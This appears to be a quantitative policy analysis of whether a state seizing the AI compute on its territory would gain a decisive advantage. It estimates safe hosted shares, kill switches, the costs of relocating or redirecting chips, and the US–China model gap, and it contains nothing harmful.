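Let k be the largest safe ratio between the compute that a seizing state ends up with and the compute that its opponents keep. A state with a hosted share *s* takes *s* and leaves 1 − *s*. The seizure is not decisive if:

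*s* ≤ k × (1 − *s*), which is the same as *s* ≤ k ÷ (1 + k)

| k | Highest safe hosted share | Fewest independent blocs that can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 3 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 4 |

If the United States seized the frontier AI computing capacity on its territory today, it would hold 74 per cent of the world's total and all other countries together would hold 26 per cent, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Today's distribution would therefore count as balanced only if a threefold lead were harmless.

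Parity (k = 1) is the natural starting point for a limit, because the seizing state then has no more compute than everyone else combined. There is good reason to set a stricter limit, because a government that has just seized every data centre on its soil can use them all for one project, while its opponents have to agree on a plan and pool chips located in several countries. If these difficulties halved the value of the opponents' compute, the limit would have to be k = 1/2 for the two sides to be equal in practice.

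### Blocs

Countries that would act together in a seizure count as one host, so the test uses their combined share. Neutral countries count for neither side. If only China resisted an American seizure, the ratio would be 74 to 10, or 7.4. If half of the compute in third countries were added to China's, the ratio would be 74 to 18, or 4.1.

A ceiling of one third on any bloc's share of computing capacity requires at least three blocs, because if there were only two, one would hold at least half. Three blocs would each have to hold exactly a third. With four, the shares could differ without any exceeding the ceiling.

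The blocs also have to stay independent. If two blocs that each host a third of the capacity seized it together, they would hold two thirds against one third, a ratio of 2, which is four times the limit of 1/2.

Many countries other than the United States and China are American allies, but whether they side with the United States may depend on the dispute. Canada, for example, might support it in a crisis over Taiwan and oppose it in a dispute over Canadian data centres. A distribution is therefore balanced only if it passes the test for every plausible grouping of countries, not just the obvious split into the United States, China and everyone else. The grouping that the United States or China would prefer is the one to check first.

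### The usable fraction

A state may not be able to run everything it takes. Let *o* be the share of world compute on its soil that it already controls, *h* the share it hosts for others, and *u* the usable fraction, meaning the part of *h* that it could run after a seizure. Its opponents keep 1 − *o* − *h*. Chips that nobody can run drop out of the balance, and the condition becomes:

*o* + *u*·*h* ≤ k(1 − *o* − *h*)

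Suppose a state controls 20 per cent of the world's compute and k is 1/2. How much could it safely host for others?

- With *u* = 1, it could host about 13 per cent. A seizure would give it 33 per cent against 67.
- With *u* = 0.2, it could host about 29 per cent. A seizure would give it 20 + 5.7 = 25.7 per cent against 51.4.

Making four fifths of the hosted chips unusable would thus let the state host more than twice as much. But if the state already controls more than the ceiling by itself, no value of *u* will help, because *u* applies only to what it hosts for others.

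For the United States, the result depends on whether its companies would resist or cooperate. If they all resisted, the 74 per cent would count as *h*, and the United States would pass the test at parity as long as the government could run no more than 35 per cent of those chips (26 ÷ 74). If they cooperated, the 74 per cent would count as *o* and the United States would fail.

### Who owns and who runs the chips

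The number of companies that would have to cooperate is small. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of those chips are abroad, but most of the owners' engineers and all of their headquarters are within reach of American courts and police. (Outside investors and developers own part of some sites, as Epoch AI notes. They could sue for compensation, but they don't run the machines.)

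American companies also run much of the capacity in other countries. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5 per cent of the total investment, and the researchers could confirm a domestic operator for just 11 per cent.

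These figures are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a stand-in for compute, and found little public information about China. They could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. Without those projects, the American share would be about 75 per cent, so 48 per cent may well be too low.

Richardson and colleagues used their result to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity is under American legal authority. They took a market researcher's figure that 54 per cent of world capacity is in the United States, added 48 per cent of the remainder, and got 76 per cent. The 54 per cent, however, covers large data centres in general. The United States now has 74 per cent of AI compute, and adding 56 per cent of the 16 per cent that is outside both the United States and China would bring the total to about 83 per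 cent.

The 26 per cent left to opponents after an American seizure includes about 9 percentage points that American companies probably run. If Washington ordered those companies to stop work and the host governments could operate only a fifth of the chips they run, the opponents would have about 19 per cent. The ratio of the American share to theirs would rise from 2.8 to 3.9.

### What an operator could withhold

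A host state that seizes a working data centre gets the chips, the customers' data and perhaps the weights of the models running on them. It doesn't get later models, and it may not get the current ones if the operator wipes the machines first.

The operator has the most leverage on the first day of a seizure. It can cancel the accounts that let staff log in, shut down the software that assigns work to the chips, and tell its engineers to go home. None of this damages the hardware, so a capable host state could install its own software and hire some of the same engineers. The usable share of the site might then rise from almost nothing to most of it within weeks or months. Later it would fall as parts failed and the manufacturer refused to replace them.

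The US government could forbid help of this kind. Its November 2026 rule on remote access covers advanced chips and the software and technology for them, according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes earlier guidance that did not define "bona fide operators" but allowed them to keep using and servicing chips "until further notice". That wording suggests that officials think they could order servicing to stop.

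No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so *u* has never been measured. Keeping *u* at 0.2 for years would almost certainly require a kill switch, because withholding spare parts and staff would only delay the host state. That delay would be shortest where seizure would matter most. Malaysia would struggle to run a site whose American operator had left, but the United States would have the operator, its staff and the chip designers on its own soil, so its usable fraction could be close to 1.

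### Rented chips and the remote-access rule

Chinese AI companies have recently learned how little they keep when they lose access to rented computing capacity. For several years they rented advanced Nvidia chips abroad that they could not legally import, and most of this renting was legal at the time. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, moved training to data centres outside the country. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the risks of using South-East Asian compute, says companies commonly train models abroad and run them at home.

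How much US computing capacity China rents is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents, out of about 20 million sold since 2022. The upper figure is the most that could be available and does not show that anyone rented that much.

The November rule closes most of this route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the restriction also applies when a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies after receiving its chips. Providers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold of about 760 H100s by dividing a customer's work between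 networked sites.

The effects came quickly. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped a rental agreement in Indonesia the same week. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) partly blames the rule for delays to a flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

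Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If the interval depends mainly on computing capacity, Moonshot would have at least half its capacity abroad. The company has a motive to overstate the effect, so this figure is only indicative.

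Washington achieved this without removing any chips from the data centres in Indonesia and Thailand, so the host governments could still seize the hardware. Only the tenants lost anything, which supports measuring balance by where the chips are.

### What a sevenfold lead has been worth

It is harder to say whether any ratio of compute would be decisive. Kyle Chan, a China researcher at Brookings, told a US congressional committee that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. He does not think it does (Kyle Chan, 2026), and the record so far supports his view.

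If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a ratio of 74 to 10 equals about 2.2 years of growth:

ln(7.4) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on a measure that combines the results of many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. If total compute alone determined how good a country's models were, Chinese models would be more than two years behind.

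Other evaluations point to a similar gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that an American government testing centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a British government finding that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind in cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

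McGuire estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months, which fits most of the evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued in July that the gap had vanished, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of web design and similar coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found K3 significantly below the frontier in cyber tasks. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index, but this is a difference in scores and does not translate directly into months.

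### Why the gap is so small

Better methods explain a large part of the difference between 26 months and seven. By the earlier calculation for the American lead, a follower who learns of new methods as they appear, and whose own compute also grows, would be about 12 months behind a leader with seven times as much compute. That leaves about five months of the difference unexplained.

Renting might explain them, but smuggling can't, because China's 10 per cent already includes smuggled chips. On the same assumptions, a lag of seven months corresponds to a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. To reach that ratio, Chinese companies would have to use about 23 per cent of the world's compute, renting 13 per cent from third countries in addition to the 10 per cent in China. The May blog post's range for rented compute is about 3 to 45 per cent of the world total, so renting could account for all the remaining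 difference or very little of it.

Distillation probably accounts for some of Chinese models' performance. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. McGuire says that distillation replaces only part of the training process. Kyle Chan agrees that its effect is limited and points to real Chinese innovations, such as designs that greatly reduce the computing and memory needed for long texts.

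The seven-month gap is a poor guide to what a US government project could do with seized compute, partly because rival companies now divide that compute, repeat each other's experiments and spend much of it on serving customers. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e for research and development, while roughly 16 million H100e were located in the United States. A government that seized all 16 million and stopped serving customers could give one project about 18 times as much research compute as OpenAI had. It would not get 18 times the progress, because the project would run short of people and ideas.

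### What would survive a seizure

If the United States seized the compute on its soil and ran a secret national project, its opponents would keep every published method and every model whose weights they had downloaded. This is a good starting position, since Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. They would also keep their researchers. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

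Chinese companies would learn less about new American methods, which would no longer appear in papers, although some would leak through staff and spies. They could no longer distill new models if the government stopped selling access to them, which it probably would if it wanted a decisive lead. The outputs they had already collected would help for a while and then become outdated.

Access to rented chips would depend on who controlled the building. Chinese companies would lose access to any they rented in buildings that American companies operated. They might keep access to those in Malaysia or Thailand if the local government sided with them, and they might even gain access that the November rule now denies them.

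The US could not switch off chips smuggled into China unless someone had built in a way to do it. Such chips may already be there. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in the country with banned Nvidia chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

After an American seizure, China's lag would therefore grow from about seven months towards 12 as renting and distillation ended, and further as secret methods accumulated. If other countries neither learned nor found better methods, they would need the full 2.2 years to reach where the seizing state was on the day of the seizure, and by then that state would have advanced further.

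### Whether the others could still train a frontier model

A lag matters less if the states left outside can still build very capable AI of their own. That suggests an absolute test of whether they keep enough compute to train a model as good as the best existing one.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one today would take about 5 × 10²⁷. Suppose that chips achieve a third of their rated speed and that the run lasts 100 days:

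5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 880,000 H100e

China hosts about 5 million H100e, more than five times what one such run needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total lower, at about 2.8 million, which would still be enough for three runs. The other countries outside the United States together have about 8 million. By this test, an American seizure today would not be decisive, despite the ratio of 2.8.

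The test is too easy to pass, for two reasons. First, a country's chips can train a model only if they work together. Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, would need about three years for the run that Colossus 2 could finish in two months, so Chinese developers would have to link many sites, and a training run spread over distant buildings is harder to keep efficient. Second, they would need spare chips for experiments and for serving users.

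Seizing compute also wouldn't give a state experience in frontier training. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that models from the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used in frontier training. If countries such as Japan and France seized chips and pooled them with others, they might have enough but still need a year or more to assemble a team that could use them.

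The compute needed for a frontier run also grows over time. At fivefold growth, the largest run two years from now would need about 22 million H100e for 100 days, more than the roughly 13 million now outside the United States. An opponent that passes the absolute test on the day of the seizure will fail it later unless it can get more chips.

### When AI does the research

Which test matters more depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. As long as people do most of the research, an opponent with a frontier model and good researchers can stay competitive with a fraction of the leader's compute. If AI systems take over most of the research, a state with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

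Davidson's estimate that a tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster gives a rough idea of the effect. Applied to two rivals, it implies that speed rises with the compute ratio to the power of about 0.7:

| Compute ratio | Relative speed of AI-driven progress |
|---|---|
| 7.4 to 1 (United States against China) | 4 to 1 |
| 2.8 to 1 (United States against everyone else) | 2 to 1 |
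| 1 to 1 (k = 1) | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 (k = 1/2) | 0.6 to 1 |

If the United States needed a year to go from automated research to superintelligence, everyone else together would need about two years and China alone about four. A year's delay at that stage could be decisive, although a seven-month delay has not been so far. But Davidson estimated the effect of more compute worldwide, not in a contest between states, and nobody has tested the estimate on a real intelligence explosion. It supports a ceiling of half or less on any one state's share of compute if automated research is close, but does not show that a state with 55 per cent would beat one with 45 per cent.

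### How fast the others could rebuild

A lead in compute also lasts only until the opponents replace what they lost. World capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. If every new chip went to the opponents after an American seizure, their 26 per cent of world capacity would grow to match the American stock in about five months and reach twice its size in about ten.

That is the most favourable case for them. It assumes the factories in Taiwan keep running at the same pace and refuse to supply the United States. It also assumes those factories can keep making chips that American companies designed, which Washington would try hard to prevent.

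China could not rebuild nearly that fast on its own. It has plenty of buildings and power but lacks chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 GW in the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. An American lead could therefore last for years against an isolated China, but a coalition that included Taiwan might close it before the seized data centres finished their first large training runs.

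## How much capacity would have to be moved, built or shared

At today's shares, if the US government seized the AI compute hosted in the United States, it would have more than everyone else combined. To prevent that, the United States would have to give up about a third of the compute it hosts, or other countries would have to nearly triple theirs. Limiting each country to a third of the world's compute would require the United States to give up more than half of what it hosts.

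If the world's AI compute is 100 units, 74 are in the United States, 10 in China and 16 in all other countries, and each unit is about half a million H100e. This reference's own calculations test two ceilings on the share a country can host. A ceiling of one half prevents a state that seizes the compute it hosts from having more than its opponents (k = 1), and a ceiling of one third limits it to half as much as they have (k = 1/2).

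### Moving existing chips

Moving a chip abroad doesn't change the world total, so the number of units that must leave the United States is its hosted share minus the ceiling:

- for one half, 74 − 50 = 24 units
- for one third, 74 − 33.3 ≈ 41 units

The 24 units are about 12 million H100e, or eight sites the size of Colossus 2.

Under the ceiling of one half, the chips could go to any country that would oppose an American seizure. The ceiling of one third is harder to meet because it also limits how much the receiving countries can host. If China took all 41 units, it would host 51 and become the new dominant host. With only three blocs, each would have to end up with a third, so China would take about 23 of the units and everyone else about 17. If China stayed at 10 units, the remaining 57 would have to be split among at least two groups of countries that would not act with each other or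 with Washington.

Parity between the United States and China requires moving half the gap between them. The United States has 74 units and China has 10, so 32 units would have to move to China, leaving each country with 42. If the countries that host the other 16 units side with the United States, together they have 90 units to China's 10, and 40 units would have to move to China.

None of these moves would have a lasting effect unless the distribution of new chips also changed. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. If it sent 24 units abroad today but kept taking 78 per cent of new chips, and world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, its share of world capacity would be back to 67 per cent within a year and above 73 per cent within two.

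### Building only outside the United States

Suppose that no American chip moves and every new chip goes to another country. The United States keeps its 74 units, and the world total has to grow until those 74 are no more than the ceiling *c*:

new units = 74 ÷ *c* − 100

This gives 48 new units for a ceiling of one half and 122 for a ceiling of one third. Building takes two or three times as many units as moving because moving a chip reduces the seizing state's capacity and adds to its opponents' capacity, while building one abroad only adds to its opponents' capacity.

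Reaching parity only by building in China would take 64 more units of compute, or 80 if the other countries sided with the United States. In the second case, China would need nine times the compute it has now.

These amounts are large compared with today's stock but not with its growth. If the stock grows 2.5-fold over the next 12 months, the world will add 150 units, the first 48 in about five months and the first 122 in about ten. But using that growth to supply these amounts would require the United States to go without new chips for the whole five or ten months. Because chip factories are already close to their limit, building abroad means diverting chips that American sites would otherwise have received.

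### Redirecting new chips

A less drastic policy would let the United States keep part of the growth. Let *s* be its share today, *f* the fraction of new compute that it takes, and *G* the factor by which the world total has grown. Its share is then:

(*s* + *f*(*G* − 1)) ÷ *G*

Setting this equal to the ceiling *c* and solving for *G* gives:

*G* = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

If the United States takes 40 per cent of new compute, its share of the total falls from 74 per cent to one half once total compute has grown by a factor of *G* = (0.74 − 0.40) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40) = 3.4. At 2.5-fold growth a year, this takes ln 3.4 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.34 years, or about 16 months.

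| US share of new compute | Time until it hosts one half | Time until it hosts one third |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 23 months | never |
| 40% | 16 months | never |
| 30% | 10 months | 34 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 18 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 13 months |
| 0% | 5 months | 10 months |

The United States' share of computing capacity will fall to the ceiling only if its share of new chips is below the ceiling. Close to the ceiling, even a small increase in its share of new chips makes this take much longer. If the United States takes 45 per cent of new chips instead of 40, its share of capacity takes seven months longer to fall to one half.

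Parity between China and the United States depends on the difference between their shares of new compute. If China took 50 per cent and the United States 20 per cent, they would be level once the world total had grown 3.1-fold, in about 15 months. But China has been getting only about 10 per cent of new compute, so this would be a far bigger change than anything the US government has considered.

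The results also depend on growth. The 2.5-fold annual figure is for newly added chips. The total stock has grown a little faster, tripling in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but its growth will settle near 2.5-fold a year if additions keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI reports hints that additions are already slowing, though the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may just be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

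Europe 2031 expects a much larger slowdown. Its forecast has the world's AI power capacity growing 2.2-fold a year now and only 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because there are too few of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Compute should grow faster than power as chips improve, but probably not enough to cancel this out. With the United States taking 40 per cent of new compute, the 16 months become:

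- 21 months if capacity doubles each year
- three years if it grows 1.5-fold
- five and a half years if it grows 1.25-fold

Redirection works quickly only during a boom, so a government that wants it has a reason not to wait.

The 16 months also start only when the chips begin to go elsewhere, which would be some time after a government decides that they should, because other countries first need buildings and power for them. If preparing these took two years and the United States kept taking 78 per cent of the chips until then, it would host about 77 per cent of capacity and need another 17 months to fall to one half.

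### Why new chips are easier to redirect than old ones

Over those 16 months, redirection would give the United States about 46 million H100e fewer than its present share of growth would, almost four times the 12 million it would have to ship abroad today. Redirection is still the better method, mainly because nobody has to give up hardware they already have. American compute would grow from 37 million H100e to 85 million, while the rest of the world's would grow from 13 million to 85 million.

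Existing chips also make up a smaller share of total capacity each month. After 16 months of growth at this pace, all the chips in the world today would account for only 29 per cent of it.

Moving a working data centre means switching it off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The 24 units draw roughly 8 GW, so they would lose up to $16 billion in revenue for each month they were idle, though the real figure would be lower because older chips earn less. A new site normally receives its chips near the end of construction, so sending them to another country instead would not interrupt any running service.

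Hardware prices give owners little reason to prefer one country over another. Servers and chips cost about the same worldwide and make up most of the investment, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Electricity prices also have limited influence, because power costs much less than depreciation. Wallstreetcn reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that annual depreciation on a 1 GW data centre is about $7.9 billion, while power costs about $1.3 billion a year even at the fairly high price of 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

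Delay makes redirection expensive. In the Carnegie model, each year's delay costs a 100 MW American site about $550 million over its life, or 5.5 per cent of its value. At today's compute per watt, the chips diverted over 16 months would need about 31 GW. If they all started running a year later than they would have in the United States, the loss would be about $170 billion. An allied government would therefore do more to attract these chips by shortening its permit process than by offering cheap power.

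Redirecting new chips to other countries would work even if total capacity stopped growing, because owners replace chips and servers every three to six years. The United States would have to lose about a third of its chips for its share to fall to one half. That would take between one and two years if all the replacements for its worn-out chips went to other countries.

The one advantage of moving existing chips is speed in an emergency. Six months after redirection began at 40 per cent, the United States would still host about 62 per cent of capacity, so a government that expected a crisis within the year couldn't rely on new chips alone. It might combine the two methods, for instance by shipping recently delivered servers not yet installed.

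### Lower and higher Chinese shares

The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest estimates of China's share, 5 and 15 per cent, keeping the ratio between the American share and that of third countries roughly constant. It also includes the 72, 10 and 18 per cent split from Epoch AI's trade records, without adjustment for the past few months.

| Units required, with shares for US / China / others | 74 / 10 / 16 | 72 / 10 / 18 | 78 / 5 / 17 | 70 / 15 / 15 |
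|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move out of the US, ceiling of one half | 24 | 22 | 28 | 20 |
| Move out of the US, ceiling of one third | 41 | 39 | 45 | 37 |
| Move to China for US–Chinese parity | 32 | 31 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| Move to China if the others side with Washington | 40 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Build outside the US, ceiling of one half | 48 | 44 | 56 | 40 |
| Build outside the US, ceiling of one third | 122 | 116 | 134 | 110 |
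| Build in China for US–Chinese parity | 64 | 62 | 73 | 55 |
| Build in China if the others side with Washington | 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Months to one half if the US takes 40% of new compute | 16 | 15 | 17 | 14 |

The uncertainty about China's compute changes the amounts but not their order of magnitude. Even in the most favourable case, 20 units would have to leave the United States to meet the ceiling of one half, which is more than all the compute in China on the same estimate. Better data on smuggling would matter most to negotiators who wanted US–Chinese parity, since parity would require moving between 27.5 and 36.5 units. They would probably also argue about the data, because China would have a reason to understate its compute so as to receive more, and the United States would have a reason to overstate China's compute.

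### Power and cost

Dividing the IT power in Epoch AI's site survey by the survey's estimated coverage of world AI compute gives:

15.7 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 34 GW

The survey estimates its coverage as a range, which implies a world total of 20 to 52 GW. The total is probably above 34 GW, because the survey measures its coverage in compute rather than power, and the older data centres it misses tend to have less efficient chips, which use more power for the same compute.

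Another Epoch AI estimate supports this. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. At a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, that rises to about 62 GW after eleven months, or between 44 and 52 GW of IT power. Some of those chips aren't running yet, and 34 GW is still a usable central figure for the ones that are. Counting every chip delivered would raise the power and cost figures in this section by about a third.

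Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion, and buildings, land and utilities for the other $12 billion. Moving existing chips requires new buildings and power connections but not new servers, so the table uses $12 billion per gigawatt for moving capacity and $38 billion for building it.

| Change | Units | IT power | Capital cost | Cost if the world has 20 to 52 GW |
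|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move out of the US, ceiling of one half | 24 | 8 GW | $100 billion | $60–150 billion |
| Move out of the US, ceiling of one third | 41 | 14 GW | $170 billion | $100–250 billion |
| Move to China for parity | 32 | 11 GW | $130 billion | $80–200 billion |
| Move to China, others with Washington | 40 | 14 GW | $160 billion | $100–250 billion |
| Build outside the US, ceiling of one half | 48 | 16 GW | $620 billion | $360–950 billion |
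| Build outside the US, ceiling of one third | 122 | 41 GW | $1.6 trillion | $0.9–2.4 trillion |
| Build in China for parity | 64 | 22 GW | $830 billion | $490 billion–1.3 trillion |
| Build in China, others with Washington | 80 | 27 GW | $1.0 trillion | $0.6–1.6 trillion |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026. Building enough capacity abroad to meet the ceiling of one half would cost a little over seven months of that spending. Most of this would not be an extra cost, because the owners would have bought the chips anyway and put them somewhere else.

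Moving looks cheap in the table because the table leaves out lost revenue and the empty halls in America. Three idle months for 24 units would add up to $49 billion, about half the cost of the new buildings. The owners would also have 8 GW of vacant buildings with working grid connections, which are scarce in the United States. The owners would very probably fill these buildings with new chips, and the American share would start to rise again. A relocation agreement would therefore need a rule for the buildings as well as the chips.

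The cost per gigawatt is uncertain. Bernstein estimated in October that a 1 GW data centre costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the type of chip, as 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports. That is 15 to 32 per cent higher than Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion, when both count the power of the whole facility. In June, Bernstein had put the cost of a site with Nvidia's Rubin chips at about $47 billion. It has since cut its estimate for one Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mostly because it changed its assumptions about memory. With some 3,560 racks per gigawatt, that cut explains nearly $6 billion of the drop from the June estimate.

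Newer chips would lower the cost of building. Wallstreetcn reports that a Rubin rack has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell rack. If the quoted speed is halved to exclude sparsity, as before, each Rubin rack is worth about 640 H100e, and a gigawatt of total power would support about 2.3 million H100e. Adding 48 units would then take about 8 GW of total power and $310 billion, roughly half the cost in the table.

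China can't count on that saving. If it reached parity using Huawei chips that delivered 480 H100e per megawatt, as at Horinger, its 64 units would need about 50 GW of IT power instead of 22. The cost is harder to estimate because Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to all hardware, and nobody knows how well that price fits Chinese chips made in much larger numbers.

### Sharing compute that stays in place

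Governments might prefer to share the compute where it is, which would not change how much of it each country hosts. They could buy part of the American data centres, sign contracts for guaranteed access, or inspect each other's sites.

If foreign governments bought half of the compute in the United States, a seizure would still leave Washington with 74 units against 26 elsewhere. In the condition from the previous section, the sale only moves 37 units from compute the host controls (*o*) to compute it hosts for others (*h*), which makes no difference unless the usable fraction *u* is below 1. Joint ownership therefore helps to the extent that the foreign owners can stop the host from running their chips, which a kill switch might allow but legal ownership alone would not.

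Access rights are even weaker because they end on the day of the seizure. Audits give other governments a warning but no additional compute.

A lower usable fraction can replace relocation to some extent. If *u* applies to all the compute in the United States, and other countries can use all of theirs, the number of units that still have to move is:

(74*u* − 26k) ÷ (*u* + k)

| Usable fraction after an American seizure | Units to move, ceiling of one half | Units to move, ceiling of one third |
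|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 41 |
| 75% | 17 | 34 |
| 50% | 7 | 24 |
| 35% | 0 | 15 |
| 20% | 0 | 3 |
| 17% | 0 | 0 |

Disabling a chip lowers the United States' share less than moving it abroad, because a disabled chip adds nothing to the opponents' capacity. To meet a ceiling of one half, the United States could send 24 units abroad or fit 48 with perfect kill switches. To meet a ceiling of one third, it could send 41 units abroad or fit 61 with the switches.

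The *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario would fit kill switches only to new chips, so the old ones would stay dangerous for some time. Suppose the United States keeps taking 78 per cent of new compute and its opponents could disable all of that share after a seizure. Washington could then run only the 74 units it has now, while the opponents' 26 would grow with their 22 per cent of additions. The two sides would be level after about 15 months. Cutting the American share of new chips to 40 per cent would bring them level just as quickly, but with kill switches the United States would give up no growth.

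The comparison favours kill switches because it assumes that every one of them works. If a fifth of the new chips kept running, parity would take about 28 months. If more than 28 per cent did, parity would never come, because the United States would be gaining usable chips faster than everyone else. By the time the switches failed, the United States would host 77 per cent of the world's compute, whereas redirection would have left it with half. Engineers at a seized site could spend months trying to bypass the switches, and *u* would rise as they succeeded, but they couldn't recover chips that had been redirected to a data centre in Norway.

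Kill switches are therefore best used as an addition to redirection. They would be most useful in the first year or two, while the American share was still well above half, if someone could install them in time.

### The three proposals

The table gives the ratio after an American seizure for Forethought's joint project, a 15 per cent European share and US–Chinese parity. A ratio of 1 or less meets the ceiling of one half, and 0.5 or less meets the ceiling of one third. The last column counts possible US partners on the American side. Where the table counts only the joint project's sites, these partners are the other four Five Eyes countries, and in the other rows they are every country except China.

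| Distribution | United States : opponents | Ratio | Ratio if partners join Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 74 : 26 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Joint project, its own sites only | 50 : 50 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Joint project, its own sites, kill switches leave a fifth usable | 10 : 50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Joint project of 18 units added to today's sites | 83 : 35 | 2.4 | 11 |
| Europe at 15 per cent in 2031 | 60 : 40 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
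| US–Chinese parity, 32 units moved | 42 : 58 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| Parity between blocs, 40 units moved | 34 : 66 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

Forethought's even split meets a threshold of one half if only the joint project's data centres count. Those data centres would matter most if members really stopped frontier training everywhere else. But a government willing to seize the project's sites could also seize private data centres and train on them.

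The project's size can be estimated from its purpose. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. A run ten times the size of today's largest would need about 8.8 million H100e for 100 days, or nearly 18 units. Adding 18 units, half of them in the United States, would lower the ratio only from 2.8 to 2.4. Adding new sites with this split could never bring the American share down to one half, because the United States already has more than half and would receive half of every addition.

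The project could instead reach parity by taking over existing American compute. It would have to take over 48 of the 74 units and move half of them abroad, the same 24 units as before.

A 15 per cent share for Europe would not meet either ceiling. The table leaves the United States with 60 per cent, but that is a share of gigawatts, which overstates China's share of compute. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at about 11 per cent of power but only 5 per cent of H100e. If China's chips stayed that far behind, the United States would have about 65 per cent of world compute in 2031 and the ratio would be nearly 1.9.

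Europe would need about 26 per cent of capacity by 2031 to bring the United States' share down to one half, assuming that nine of every ten percentage points Europe gained continued to come from the United States. Europe's share of the world economy is also roughly 26 per cent.

US–Chinese parity protects best against a seizure by the United States alone, but how well it works depends on what the third countries do. If they joined Washington, the ratio would be 58 to 42. Moving 40 units instead of 32 would remove that imbalance, but China would then host 50 units, and its bloc would hold 66 against 34 if the third countries sided with Beijing.

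No division of compute between the United States and China can remove this weakness. For neither possible alliance to exceed half of the 100 units, the United States and the third countries together must have no more than 50, and so must China and the third countries. Adding these two totals counts the third countries' units twice, so both limits can hold only if the third countries have none. If they have 16, the most even division gives the United States and China 42 each. Whichever side won over all the third countries would then have 58 units, about 1.4 times as many as the other. If the third countries' units were split evenly between the two sides, each would have 50.

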